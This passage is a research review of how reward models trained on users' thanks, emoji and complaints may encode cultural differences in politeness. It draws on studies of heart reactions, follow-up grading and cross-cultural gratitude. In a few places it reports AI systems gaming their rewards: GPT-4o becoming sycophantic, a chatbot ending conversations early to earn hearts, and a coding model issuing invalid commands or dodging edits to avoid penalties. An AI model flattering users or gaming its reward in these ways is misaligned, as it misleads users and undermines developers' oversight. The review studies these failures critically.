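# Cultural bias when reward models learn from how users express satisfaction

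## What it means to learn from how users react

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. These judgements have mostly come from workers hired to give them, and developers now also use ordinary users' reactions, such as thanks, complaints, tone, emoji and clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Such reactions are cheap to collect and come from the people the product is for. But communities differ in how readily their members thank, praise and complain, so two equally satisfied people can react very differently. A chatbot trained on these reactions may end up reflecting one group's idea of a good answer.

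Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet. Both get the same answer, it works the first time, and they are equally pleased. One replies "Thank you so much, perfect!" and the other replies "How do I sort by date?"

What a training system records for each user depends on the rule that turns messages into data. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple rule in which words such as "thanks" in the next message raise the score by at most 1 point, and words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower it by 1. The thankful user's message gets a positive score, while the brisk user's message gets zero because it contains none of these words. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers programmers' conversations with AI assistants, has a labelling guide that treats "thanks!" as evidence of a "Satisfied" user and labels a plain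 statement of a new task "Cannot Judge". The guide also accepts a smooth move to the next step as a sign of satisfaction, so the brisk user might still be labelled "Satisfied", although the guide's example of a smooth move begins with the word "Perfect".

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used heart-emoji reactions from Meta's chatbot. They recorded an answer as 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. If the thankful user taps the heart and the brisk user does not, the brisk user's satisfaction is recorded as the same 0 as an annoyed user's silence. This is worse than a label of "Cannot Judge", which would only lose the brisk user's opinion, because the 0 counts against an answer the user liked. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats missing reactions as a basic difficulty, since silence is not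 definitely negative and some answers draw reactions more readily than others, however satisfied the user is. The cultural worry is that some people also react more readily than others, even when they are equally satisfied.

### How judgements train a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on scores for its own answers. In the scoring stage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

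People cannot rate every answer this process produces, so developers train another model, called the reward model, to predict how good people would judge an answer to be. The reward model learns from preference data, which are records of which answers people preferred or how they rated them. The chatbot in training, called the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy isn't trained directly on people's judgments, so if the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the policy will produce more of that kind.

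Preference data from hired annotators usually comes from comparisons. A worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, following written guidelines. Every worker gives a verdict because that is the job, and it matters little whether a worker is effusive or dour because the same person judges both answers. The weakness lies in who the workers are. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, and whom developers collect feedback from was already one of their themes. Han and colleagues turn to users directly because, they argue, experts with a rulebook may not share everyday users' priorities.

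Ordinary users typically see one answer and don't have to respond to it. Some give explicit feedback by pressing a button or picking an emoji. Otherwise, developers must rely on implicit feedback, inferring a judgement from what the user writes or does next. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude and praise, and signs of dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision, and found either in only about 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Behaviour without words is also ambiguous. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long session may mean the user is absorbed or confused.

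Developers therefore often rely on a satisfaction reader, a classifier or language model that labels a user's message as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral. The feedback it extracts does not always lead to better answers. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether a model could improve by learning from the content of users' feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative. The content helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

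The change from annotators to users matters for cultural bias mainly because the system now compares reactions from different people, such as one user's thanks and another user's silence. Habits of expression largely cancel out when a single annotator judges both answers, but they can directly affect the data when the reactions come from different users.

### Satisfaction, expression and benefit

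Satisfaction here means how well an answer met the user's wants, whether or not the user says so. Expressed satisfaction is how the user visibly responds, whether with thanks, praise, a complaint, a reaction, a rating or silence. In the spreadsheet case, the users are equally satisfied but express it differently. A user can also express satisfaction without being satisfied. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) includes experiments with a simulated user instructed to make a "polite complaint" by saying thanks and then asking for the same thing again in other words. A rule that checks only for "thanks" would count that as a success.

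How much an answer actually helps the user, for example by producing a correct spreadsheet or a better essay, is also distinct from how satisfied the user feels. People can be sincerely pleased with help that does them little good, or irritated by help that works.

The second of these happened in a Microsoft Research experiment from October 2026. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues had 297 people in the United States each write two professional briefs with an AI writing assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on launching hybrid work for a client. For the first brief, 153 of them used a version that made them plan. Before the assistant drafted anything, on-screen panels showed questions about what the brief should convey, who would read it and what it should achieve, then offered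 ways to break the task into parts. The other 144 had an ordinary chat window beside an editable document. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief.

The planning version led to better briefs. A language model scored all 594 briefs on seven criteria, and the planning version's users scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the first task, a modest gain. On the second task, when they no longer had the panels, they still scored 0.21 higher. Human raters read a sample of 107 briefs, and their scores showed a larger advantage than the language model's. Yet users of the planning version rated their assistant less helpful, at 4.40 out of 5 against 4.77 for the ordinary version. They also felt less in control and reported more mental strain.

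The ratings may well have measured satisfaction accurately, but not quality. The planners spent about 28 minutes on the first brief and the others about 16, and someone who wants to finish a job has good reason to rate a tool lower for taking longer. A developer who chose between the two versions on those ratings would still have picked the one that led to worse briefs. The quality scores are somewhat uncertain, since the language model's scores matched the human raters' only moderately. All the participants had English as their first language and lived in one country, so the experiment compares satisfaction with benefit but does not test the effect of culture. No one trained a model on the ratings.

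Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar, but with weaker evidence that users benefited. They gave one language model several sets of instructions and had about 400 people use the resulting versions to discuss policy or write emails. The model scored 81.9% on a truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept pushing back when it was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, compared with 59.6% when it had no special instructions. Participants found the more accurate version less satisfying and less respectful, but the quality of their finished emails did not differ detectably between versions. The study therefore shows that approval can diverge from reliability, but leaves open whether the more reliable assistant benefited these users.

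In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. Training for the update had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. OpenAI concluded that this signal can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift, though it blamed the combination of several changes.

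These cases matter to the cultural question mainly because they show the limits of what a solution could achieve. Even if developers learned to read every user's satisfaction perfectly, with no group at a disadvantage, they would still be measuring only what pleases people. The argument about culture concerns an earlier gap, between being pleased and showing it.

### The argument

A politeness norm is a community's shared expectation about when and how to thank, praise, soften or complain. The worry that such norms distort training rests on four premises:

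1. Groups with different politeness norms express equal satisfaction differently.
2. They do so with chatbots as well as with people.
3. The satisfaction reader does not correct for the difference, and may make it worse.
4. Training carries the difference into which answers the reward model scores highest.

If all four hold, the policy learns to treat as "good" what the more expressive groups like.

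Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one that prefers a bare instruction and one that prefers an instruction with the reasons explained. Each group is equally pleased when it gets what it prefers, but the first says thanks on 30% of these occasions and the second on 10%. A system that counts thanks will credit the bare instruction with three times as many successes, only because the people who prefer it say thanks more often.

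The example also assumes that the groups prefer different answers, which the four premises only partly state. If both groups preferred the bare instruction, most of the thanks would come from the more expressive group, but it would still be right to favor the bare instruction. Unequal expression causes harm when preferences differ, because the more expressive group's preferences then count for more.

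### Bias and real differences in taste

Cultural bias arises when people who are equally satisfied express it differently and the system treats that difference as a difference in the quality of the answer. A difference in taste between cultures is not itself a bias. If users in one country want formality and full explanations, and users in another find both tiresome, a fair system should learn that. A reward model that scored the same answer differently for the two audiences could therefore be working correctly.

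If one group thanks a chatbot half as often as another, raw logs are not enough to establish why. Members of the first group may be just as satisfied but less inclined to say so, or they may want a different sort of answer. The chatbot may also serve them badly, for example by often misunderstanding their dialect, in which case the lower rate of thanks reflects worse service. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence of satisfaction that does not depend on the same norms of politeness, such as a check on whether the answer solved the problem, or a private question to the user. Neither is perfect, because a solved problem is more direct evidence of benefit than of satisfaction, and people differ in how they use rating scales, whatever they are rating.

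The distinction matters in practice because a careless correction can do harm. If a developer assumed that all groups were equally satisfied and scaled up the quieter group's thanks to match, but that group had in fact received poor service, the correction would erase the evidence of it.

### What would count against each premise

No known study follows a politeness norm from a conversation to a trained model. Each piece of evidence bears on only one of the argument's four premises, and the conclusion depends on all four being true.

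The claim that groups express equal satisfaction differently would be weaker if research across cultures found that the differences shrink or vanish when the occasion is the same. People thank a friend, a shop assistant and a boss in different ways, so a comparison that mixes these occasions can produce a cultural difference where there is none. The claim would also be much weaker if people within each community varied so widely that their community did little to predict how they express satisfaction.

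Even if cultures reliably differ in how people express satisfaction to each other, the difference might not carry over to chatbots. Users don't have to protect a chatbot's standing or maintain a friendship with it, so people everywhere could come to make requests in the same terse style. Conversation logs in which different groups thank and complain at the same rates after equally satisfying answers would be evidence against the second premise.

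A capable satisfaction reader might infer from context that one user's calm follow-up question means the same thing as another's lavish praise. Comparing its labels with users' own reports of satisfaction, group by group, would test this. Equal accuracy across groups would be encouraging but not quite enough, since the reader could still give too many "satisfied" labels to one group and too few to the other. If the labels were equally accurate and the errors leaned the same way for every group, that would be evidence against the premise.

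The difference could disappear during training in several ways. Developers combine user signals with other rewards, such as those for correctness and safety, and these may outweigh the difference. They can also compare a user's reactions with that user's usual behaviour, so that habitual thanks count for little. The most direct evidence against the fourth premise would be a reward model that learned from clearly unequal signals and still scored each group's preferred answers in line with that group's actual satisfaction.

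## How models are trained on thanks, complaints and reactions

Researchers were already training chatbots on users' unprompted reactions when Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) published *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They took 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, and graded each of the bot's remarks by the message that followed it. One of their rules graded a remark as good only if the user's next message had at least five words and a classifier labelled it joyful, so a plain "thanks" counted against the remark it answered. Choosing replies likely to bring joy cut the share of controversial remarks from 17% to 8.5%, while choosing replies likely to get any answer raised it to 24.5%.

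In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from a million logged conversations. Corrections, rephrased requests and other negative reactions outnumbered praise by about 15 to 1. They found this unsurprising because a correction, unlike thanks, may get the user a better answer. They tested the extraction on a hand-labelled sample that included only English conversations.

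Praise is so scarce that a few demonstrative users can supply most of it. The imbalance also means habits of complaining may matter as much as habits of thanking. Later systems differ in how much they rely on a user's tone, and those that use one-tap reactions rely on it most.

### Hearts and thumbs

Much of the appeal of a heart or a thumbs-up is that it needs little interpreting. In Meta's AI chatbot, a user gives a heart by pressing and holding a message and then picking the heart, and Han and colleagues found that only about one message in a thousand receives one. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted which users would keep using the chatbot. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week, compared with 5% for the same rise in thumbs-up. The published figure for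 hearts combines all users, so hearts may predict continued use everywhere or only where people use them freely.

For the reward model, Han and colleagues assembled 1 million answers, each labeled by whether it received a heart and accompanied by up to ten earlier turns of conversation. They oversampled answers with hearts to make up 10% of the set, because at the natural rate a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. Oversampling multiplies every group's hearts by the same factor, so a group that gives 70% of the hearts in the logs still gives about 70% of them in the training set.

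The reward model, called P[Love], estimates the probability p that an answer will get a heart. Training penalises the model by −log p when the answer got a heart and by −log(1 − p) when it did not, so every answer without a heart pushes p down.

The team then trained three versions of a chatbot built on Llama 3, Meta's language model. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, a reward model picked the best, and training moved the chatbot towards it, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. For all three versions, the team set a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models that had learned from paid annotators. The versions differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

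| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but a few users could account for many of the hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

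Han and colleagues read through the answers and found that the tone had become "more positive and bubbly". The answers had more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers also judged that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and was therefore useful mainly for style.

People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, so the version with the most weight on hearts began producing goodbyes before users had finished, sometimes turn after turn, especially when a prompt was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

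This is close to what the cultural argument predicts. Users' habit of pressing the heart as they left had little to do with whether a farewell was a good answer, yet it influenced the reward model and changed what the chatbot wrote. This supports the fourth premise, that training passes such habits on to the chatbot. The parallel is limited because this habit was tied to a word in the answers themselves. A group's readiness to give hearts would affect the chatbot only if the group also preferred different answers and the reward model could detect that difference.

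Han and colleagues report results by use case but not by country, language or dialect, so the extra hearts may have come from users everywhere or mostly from people who already gave them freely. Their main check on the reward model does not show which. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, average P[Love] scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the live change in hearts. But people who never press the heart do not contribute to a change in the rate of hearts, so a reward model could pass this check even if its scores did not reflect what those people like.

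A further experiment tested whether a reward model can learn from reactions to single answers as well as from side-by-side comparisons. The team took a public set of annotators' comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining answer 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. This suggests that losing the pairs does little harm, but the experiment didn't test the effect of differences in how readily people press a feedback button, because every label came from an annotator who had compared two answers.

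Another group at Meta relied less on reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group trained models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so annotators' preferences remained the main reward. They used only the predictions of thumbs up and of whether the user would continue, and only to help choose which answers went into the training data.

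Even so, the share of their replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, and emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 before the team curbed it. Paid annotators supplied most of the reward, so the more cheerful tone does not by itself prove that users' reactions caused it.

Nie and colleagues also controlled the mix of places and languages in the conversations they sampled, but this does not correct for differences in how readily people in each place click thumbs up or thumbs down. The only language-specific problem they reported involved Hindi. Some users who wrote in Hindi got replies in English, and the team found that the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. After they collected extra preference data to correct this, failures on a set of hard cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. The fault was unrelated to politeness, but it shows that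 a reward model for a widely used product can favour the wrong answers for one group of users, and that targeted data can largely fix the problem.

The best-known case of user feedback changing a product is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

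Testing before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same kind of feedback helped both to train the model and to approve it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead, finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and later withdrew the update.

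In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to placing too much weight on short-term feedback. It also said that with 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", no single default could suit everyone. This concerns differences in taste, and neither statement compares how users in different places give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode is good evidence that user signals can help change a deployed model's manner within a single update, but it is not evidence of a cultural effect.

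### Grading the next message

Written replies are far more common than heart reactions, but they have to be interpreted. The keyword method in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* keeps a running average of each user's scores and makes smaller updates when a new score is close to that average, so habitual thanks count for less. However, the system adapts to individual users rather than training one reward model for everyone.

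In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model entirely from follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, a language model labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The team read some of the neutral ones and found that about 86% were simply new requests.

The full dataset has five levels of satisfaction. The examples below come from the instructions for the language model that did the labelling.

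| Level | Example of a user's message | Grade in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You forgot to mention the limitations." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "How does this apply to Y?" | dropped |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

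The instructions make neutral the default label and require strong evidence for any other. This prevents wild guesses, but it also makes the label depend on tone. Positive engagement requires "clear positive emotion" as well as a meaningful extension of the topic. "How does this apply to Y?" and "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" both take the conversation further, but only the second includes a word that expresses emotion, "Interesting". Labels for complaints also depend on wording. For the same omission, one user might write "This is wrong" and get a 1, another might point out what is missing and get a 2, and a third might ask so gently whether there is anything to add that the message counts as neutral.

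Other designs put less weight on warmth. The reader in *Learning through Discernment* gives an attempt 80 out of 100 if the user finds it acceptable or builds on it, even if the user doesn't sound pleased. *WILDREWARD* has a partial safeguard for unclear messages. The labelling model may judge the answer instead, moving the label up to positive engagement if the answer is excellent or down to rejection if it is poor. Peng and colleagues do not report how many labels were assigned this way.

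They then dropped the remaining neutral cases. This penalizes reserved users less than Han and colleagues' method, which counts silence as a 0, but it still penalizes them. Suppose two groups are each satisfied with 80 of every 100 answers and complain about 10 of the other 20. One group expresses its satisfaction eight times and the other twice. After the neutral messages are dropped, 8 of the first group's 18 labels are positive (44%), compared with 2 of the second group's 12 (17%), even though both groups were equally satisfied.

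Peng and colleagues also relabelled a neutral message as positive when it was close in meaning to a message with positive feedback within two turns. They thought that if a user praises one answer, nearby answers on the same subject are probably good too. They checked 20 cases and found that 90% supported the idea. The rule added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%, but only from conversations in which the user had already shown some pleasure. It may therefore widen the gap between users who express their satisfaction and those who don't.

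The result was a dataset of about 186,000 answers with grades from 1 to 4. The reward model learns from them by estimating three probabilities: that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training penalises each estimate separately, with the same kind of loss that Han and colleagues used for hearts. This is called an ordinal loss, because it uses the order of the grades without assuming that the steps between them are equal. The final score is

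R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. The last term separates a 3 from a 4, which is largely the difference between sounding interested and saying thanks, so the way users like to phrase their approval can add up to a full point to an answer's score.

Still, users' messages clearly carry information about quality. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more polished wrong one, the larger *WILDREWARD* model scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best conventional model in the comparison. When Peng and colleagues used that model to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Discarding user reactions because of cultural bias would mean losing gains like these.

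However, those benchmarks measure general quality and can't show whose tastes a reward model has learned. Peng and colleagues also tested how well the reward model predicted real users' reactions, but first removed complaints they judged to reflect personal preference rather than a poor answer. That makes sense for measuring quality, but it removes many of the cases where a difference in taste between groups would appear.

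Users often complain when a chatbot properly declines a harmful request. A second pass by the labelling model found and corrected about 572 such complaints, roughly 0.3% of the dataset. Without this correction, the score of the reward model with 4 billion parameters fell from 90.4 to 28.5 on test cases where refusing was right, but rose from 72.0 to 97.0 on harmless requests that deserved an answer.

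A few hundred labels that all lean the same way can evidently have a large effect when they concern one narrow kind of answer. Differences in politeness are probably spread over many topics, so we have no reason to expect an effect of the same size. Still, a developer can't dismiss a bias just because it affects a small share of the data.

Peng and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward models trained on more users did consistently better. This is encouraging, since a few heavy users could skew a dataset towards their own habits. But the additional users may not come from more cultures. The team kept only English and Chinese conversations and did not report separate results for each language. Conversations in both languages are graded on one scale, where the top grade means the user openly showed satisfaction. Even if the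 labelling model graded both languages accurately, it would still be unclear whether equally satisfied English and Chinese speakers reach the top grade equally often.

### Learning what the user wanted changed

Users who complain usually also indicate what they want changed. One user may write "Label the y-axis", and another may apologise for the trouble, praise the chart and ask whether the y-axis could possibly have a label. Both are requesting the same change, but a system that grades tone might classify the first message as negative and the second as positive. A system that learns from the request can learn the same thing from both.

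Shi and colleagues took this approach in *WildFeedback*, also using WildChat. They found 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones, and built their preference data mainly around the complaints. GPT-4 summarised what each user seemed to want, and a language model then wrote a new answer using the summary. This became the preferred answer. The rejected answer was either the one the user had complained about or a fresh one written without the summary. The resulting dataset had 20,281 examples. When GPT-4 judged the pairs without the summaries, it tended to pick the rejected answers. With the summaries, its choices moved closer to what the users wanted. The complaints evidently contained information about these users' wishes that a general idea of a good answer did not.

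Liu and colleagues used a similar method and got mixed results, better on short questions than on long ones. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, rewrite answers that users had complained about. In one condition it was given the complaint, and in the other it was given only the original request. They then trained two smaller models on the rewrites. With complaints from WildChat, one of these models, Vicuna, scored 6.86 on the short questions of MT-Bench when the rewrites had used the complaint and 6.38 when they had not. On WildBench, a longer and harder test, it scored 23.4 with the complaint and 28.0 without it. Vicuna had scored 26.0 on WildBench before this training, so training on the rewrites that used the complaint lowered its score.

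One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The effect could also vary by culture, which they did not test. If some communities leave more unsaid than others, a model that learns to infer what is missing could suit members of those communities better and annoy people who mean exactly what they write.

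Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative was no more reliable. Liu and colleagues also trained models to favour answers that had drawn praise and avoid answers that had drawn complaints. Mistral, the other small model, improved on most measures, but Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. Praise was sometimes a poor guide to the quality of an answer. In logs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests, to encourage it to continue.

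Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both labels and rewritten answers. They show the model the conversation a second time, now with the user's next message included as a hint about the future. For each token of the original answer, that is, each word or piece of a word, they compare how probable the model finds it with the hint and without:

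A = log [ P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation) ].

Training makes the token more likely in similar situations if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose the model wrote "Hey" at the start of a work email and the user then asked for a formal version. If the hint lowers the probability of "Hey" from 0.20 to 0.05, then A is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and the model learns to avoid "Hey" in similar situations without anyone having to decide whether the user was pleased.

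The values are close to zero when the next message is unrelated to the answer. In one of their examples, a user receives an email draft and then asks for 27 times 4. By the same logic, the brisk user with the spreadsheet would have almost no effect on training, good or bad.

With this method, Kleine Buening and colleagues got modest gains from only 14,000 *WildFeedback* conversations. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five of their main benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, it rose from 49.3 to 51.9. A smaller Qwen3 model gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

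Tone still affects this method. A positive reaction to the answer produces strong values, so open praise can reinforce what the model wrote. Tone also affects which conversations are used for training, because a satisfaction reader selected the conversations in *WildFeedback*. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeated the training on randomly chosen conversations, which avoids that filter, and the gains shrank. The AlpacaEval score reached 50.7, and performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly.

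The method also depends on people asking for changes. Someone who thinks it rude to ask twice, and quietly fixes the email by hand, gives the model nothing to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their training amounts to maximising the satisfaction of the user in the conversation, but the proof relies on idealised assumptions about how users respond, which may not hold when some users are more willing to speak up than others. The method should therefore be less sensitive to how politely people complain, but still sensitive to whether they complain. No one has yet tested either claim by comparing cultural groups.

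Some companies now run this kind of learning continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the programming software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.

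Manners affect the measure of dissatisfied messages more than the measure of lasting edits. Polite and curt programmers will both delete code that doesn't work, so lasting edits are a fairly neutral sign that the help was useful. Dissatisfied messages depend on how willing people are to complain and on the software used to recognise complaints. Jackson and colleagues do not describe that software.

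Their experience also shows how easily a live system can drift. At first they discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool. Because these commands were never penalised, the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The developers fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. They caught the second by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward. Both problems affected behaviour that the company could measure on average across all its users. A gradual shift towards the preferences of the users who complain most openly could occur without worsening these averages, and only a developer who compared results group by group would see it.

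## How thanking and complaining differ across cultures and dialects

Researchers can test the first premise, that groups express equal satisfaction differently, without a chatbot. Since the late 1970s, linguists in cross-cultural pragmatics have compared how people in different communities request, apologise, thank and complain, focusing mainly on wording. But a system that learns from reactions is also affected by how often people react at all. The best evidence on that comes from recordings of people helping one another at home.

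### Thanks, complaints and face

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the most influential account of politeness in 1978 and revised it in 1987. Their central idea is face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of what one wants, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Many everyday acts threaten face, so speakers phrase them with care. On this theory, how carefully they do so depends on the hearer's power over the speaker, the social distance between them, and how much the act imposes.

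Complaining threatens the hearer's face, because it points out a fault and often demands a remedy. Farnia and Abdul Sattar explain in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Iranians' and Malays' Expressions of Gratitude* that Brown and Levinson classed thanking as a threat to the speaker's own negative face, since the speaker "accepts a debt, humbles his own face". Equally satisfied people may therefore behave differently. People may not say thanks if they see no debt, and those anxious not to embarrass others may keep a complaint to themselves.

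The main objection is that Brown and Levinson took a Western picture of politeness, in which individuals choose tactics to protect themselves and others, and applied it to everyone. Japanese speakers have been the usual counterexample. In *Cross-cultural and Intercultural Pragmatics*, McConachy and Spencer-Oatey describe a 1986 study by Hill and colleagues that asked Japanese and American participants which phrases they could use to borrow a pen from various people. The Americans would use many of the same phrases with a wide range of people, while the Japanese matched the phrase much more closely to the relationship. Hill and colleagues called this conformity to one's social place "discernment" and contrasted it with "volition", or active choice.

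If a polite phrase mostly reflects the relationship, it is weaker evidence of how pleased the speaker is. But the contrast is easy to overstate. Hill and colleagues found both kinds of politeness in both countries, and later linguists criticised the distinction for encouraging stereotypes. For the first premise, whether people who get the same help thank at different rates matters more than which theory is right.

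### How often people thank each other

Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, studied how speakers of eight languages on five continents thank each other. They left cameras running unattended in homes and communities, then collected all 1,597 requests for something to be done immediately, such as passing the salt, from samples of the footage. The other person clearly complied or refused in 1,057 cases, and complied with 928 of those requests.

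The researchers then checked whether the person who had asked showed any appreciation. They counted much more than the word "thanks", including nods and remarks such as "Sweet", which an English speaker said after getting permission to take a biscuit. One speaker of Murrinhpatha, an Australian language, told a helper, "That's right, you're beautiful".

| Language | Where people spoke it | Appreciation after successful requests | Rate |
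|---|---|---|---|
| Cha'palaa | Ecuador | 0 of 97 | 0% |
| Siwu | Ghana | 1 of 125 | 0.8% |
| Lao | Laos | 2 of 99 | 2.0% |
| Polish | Poland | 3 of 139 | 2.2% |
| Russian | Russia | 4 of 129 | 3.1% |
| Murrinhpatha | Northern Australia | 3 of 67 | 4.5% |
| Italian | Italy | 20 of 148 | 13.5% |
| English | United Kingdom | 18 of 124 | 14.5% |

Floyd and colleagues found that, across eight languages, people expressed appreciation for help only 5.5% of the time. Even English speakers usually accepted help without expressing appreciation. The researchers conclude that everyday cooperation relies on an unspoken understanding of what people owe each other, and they call the variation between languages minor.

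That is fair given their question, which was whether cooperation depends on people voicing gratitude. But for a system that learns from thanks, the ratio between groups matters more than the overall level. In the pooled counts, English and Italian speakers showed appreciation after 14% of successful requests, and speakers of the other six languages after 2%. English and Italian accounted for 29% of the successful requests but 75% of the appreciation. If these had been chatbot logs, a reward model trained only on positive reactions would have learned mostly from English and Italian speakers.

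The size of the gap is uncertain because the counts are small. In the study's statistical model, the odds of appreciation were about 21 times as high in English as in Siwu, but Siwu speakers expressed appreciation only once, and the margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 160 times. English and Italian clearly differed from Siwu, while Lao, Polish, Russian and Murrinhpatha did not. Because the Polish and Russian rates were low, the divide is not between Europe and everywhere else.

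This study supports the first premise in one of its harder tests, because the difference between languages remained even when the occasions were alike. Nearly all were small favours among people who knew each other, and everyone in the comparison got what they had asked for. But nobody asked the participants how pleased they were, so equal satisfaction is an assumption. Floyd and colleagues also looked for appreciation only after successful requests. Without knowing how often people sound appreciative after a refusal, we cannot tell how well thanks separate good outcomes from bad ones in each language.

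The rates also apply only to homes and neighbourhoods. Floyd and colleagues compared their figures with earlier research on shops and other services and judged that English speakers and other Westerners thank more often in those settings. Saying "thank you" can seem bizarre to speakers of Lao or Siwu, and Cha'palaa has no conventional way to say it, so the gap between these languages and English might be even wider in shops. It might also be narrower, if people everywhere are more formal with strangers. The researchers left out formal and institutional settings, so we can't tell from their recordings.

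### What thanks respond to

People don't say thanks for most favours, so something must prompt them when they do. In *Doing more than expected*, Zinken and colleagues examined informal conversations in British English, German, Italian, Polish and Telugu, a language of southern India. They found that when people thank someone for complying with a request, they treat the help as more than they could have taken for granted. These expectations may be long-standing, as between a parent and child, or may form within a single conversation.

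deSouza, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The Gratitude Opportunity Space*, observed similar behaviour in video of American and British families and friends. At one breakfast a woman could not find the sugar, and two people looked around the table for it. She said "Thank you" once one of them had found it and begun to pass it, before she had the bowl in her hands. deSouza and colleagues take her to have been acknowledging the search as well as the sugar.

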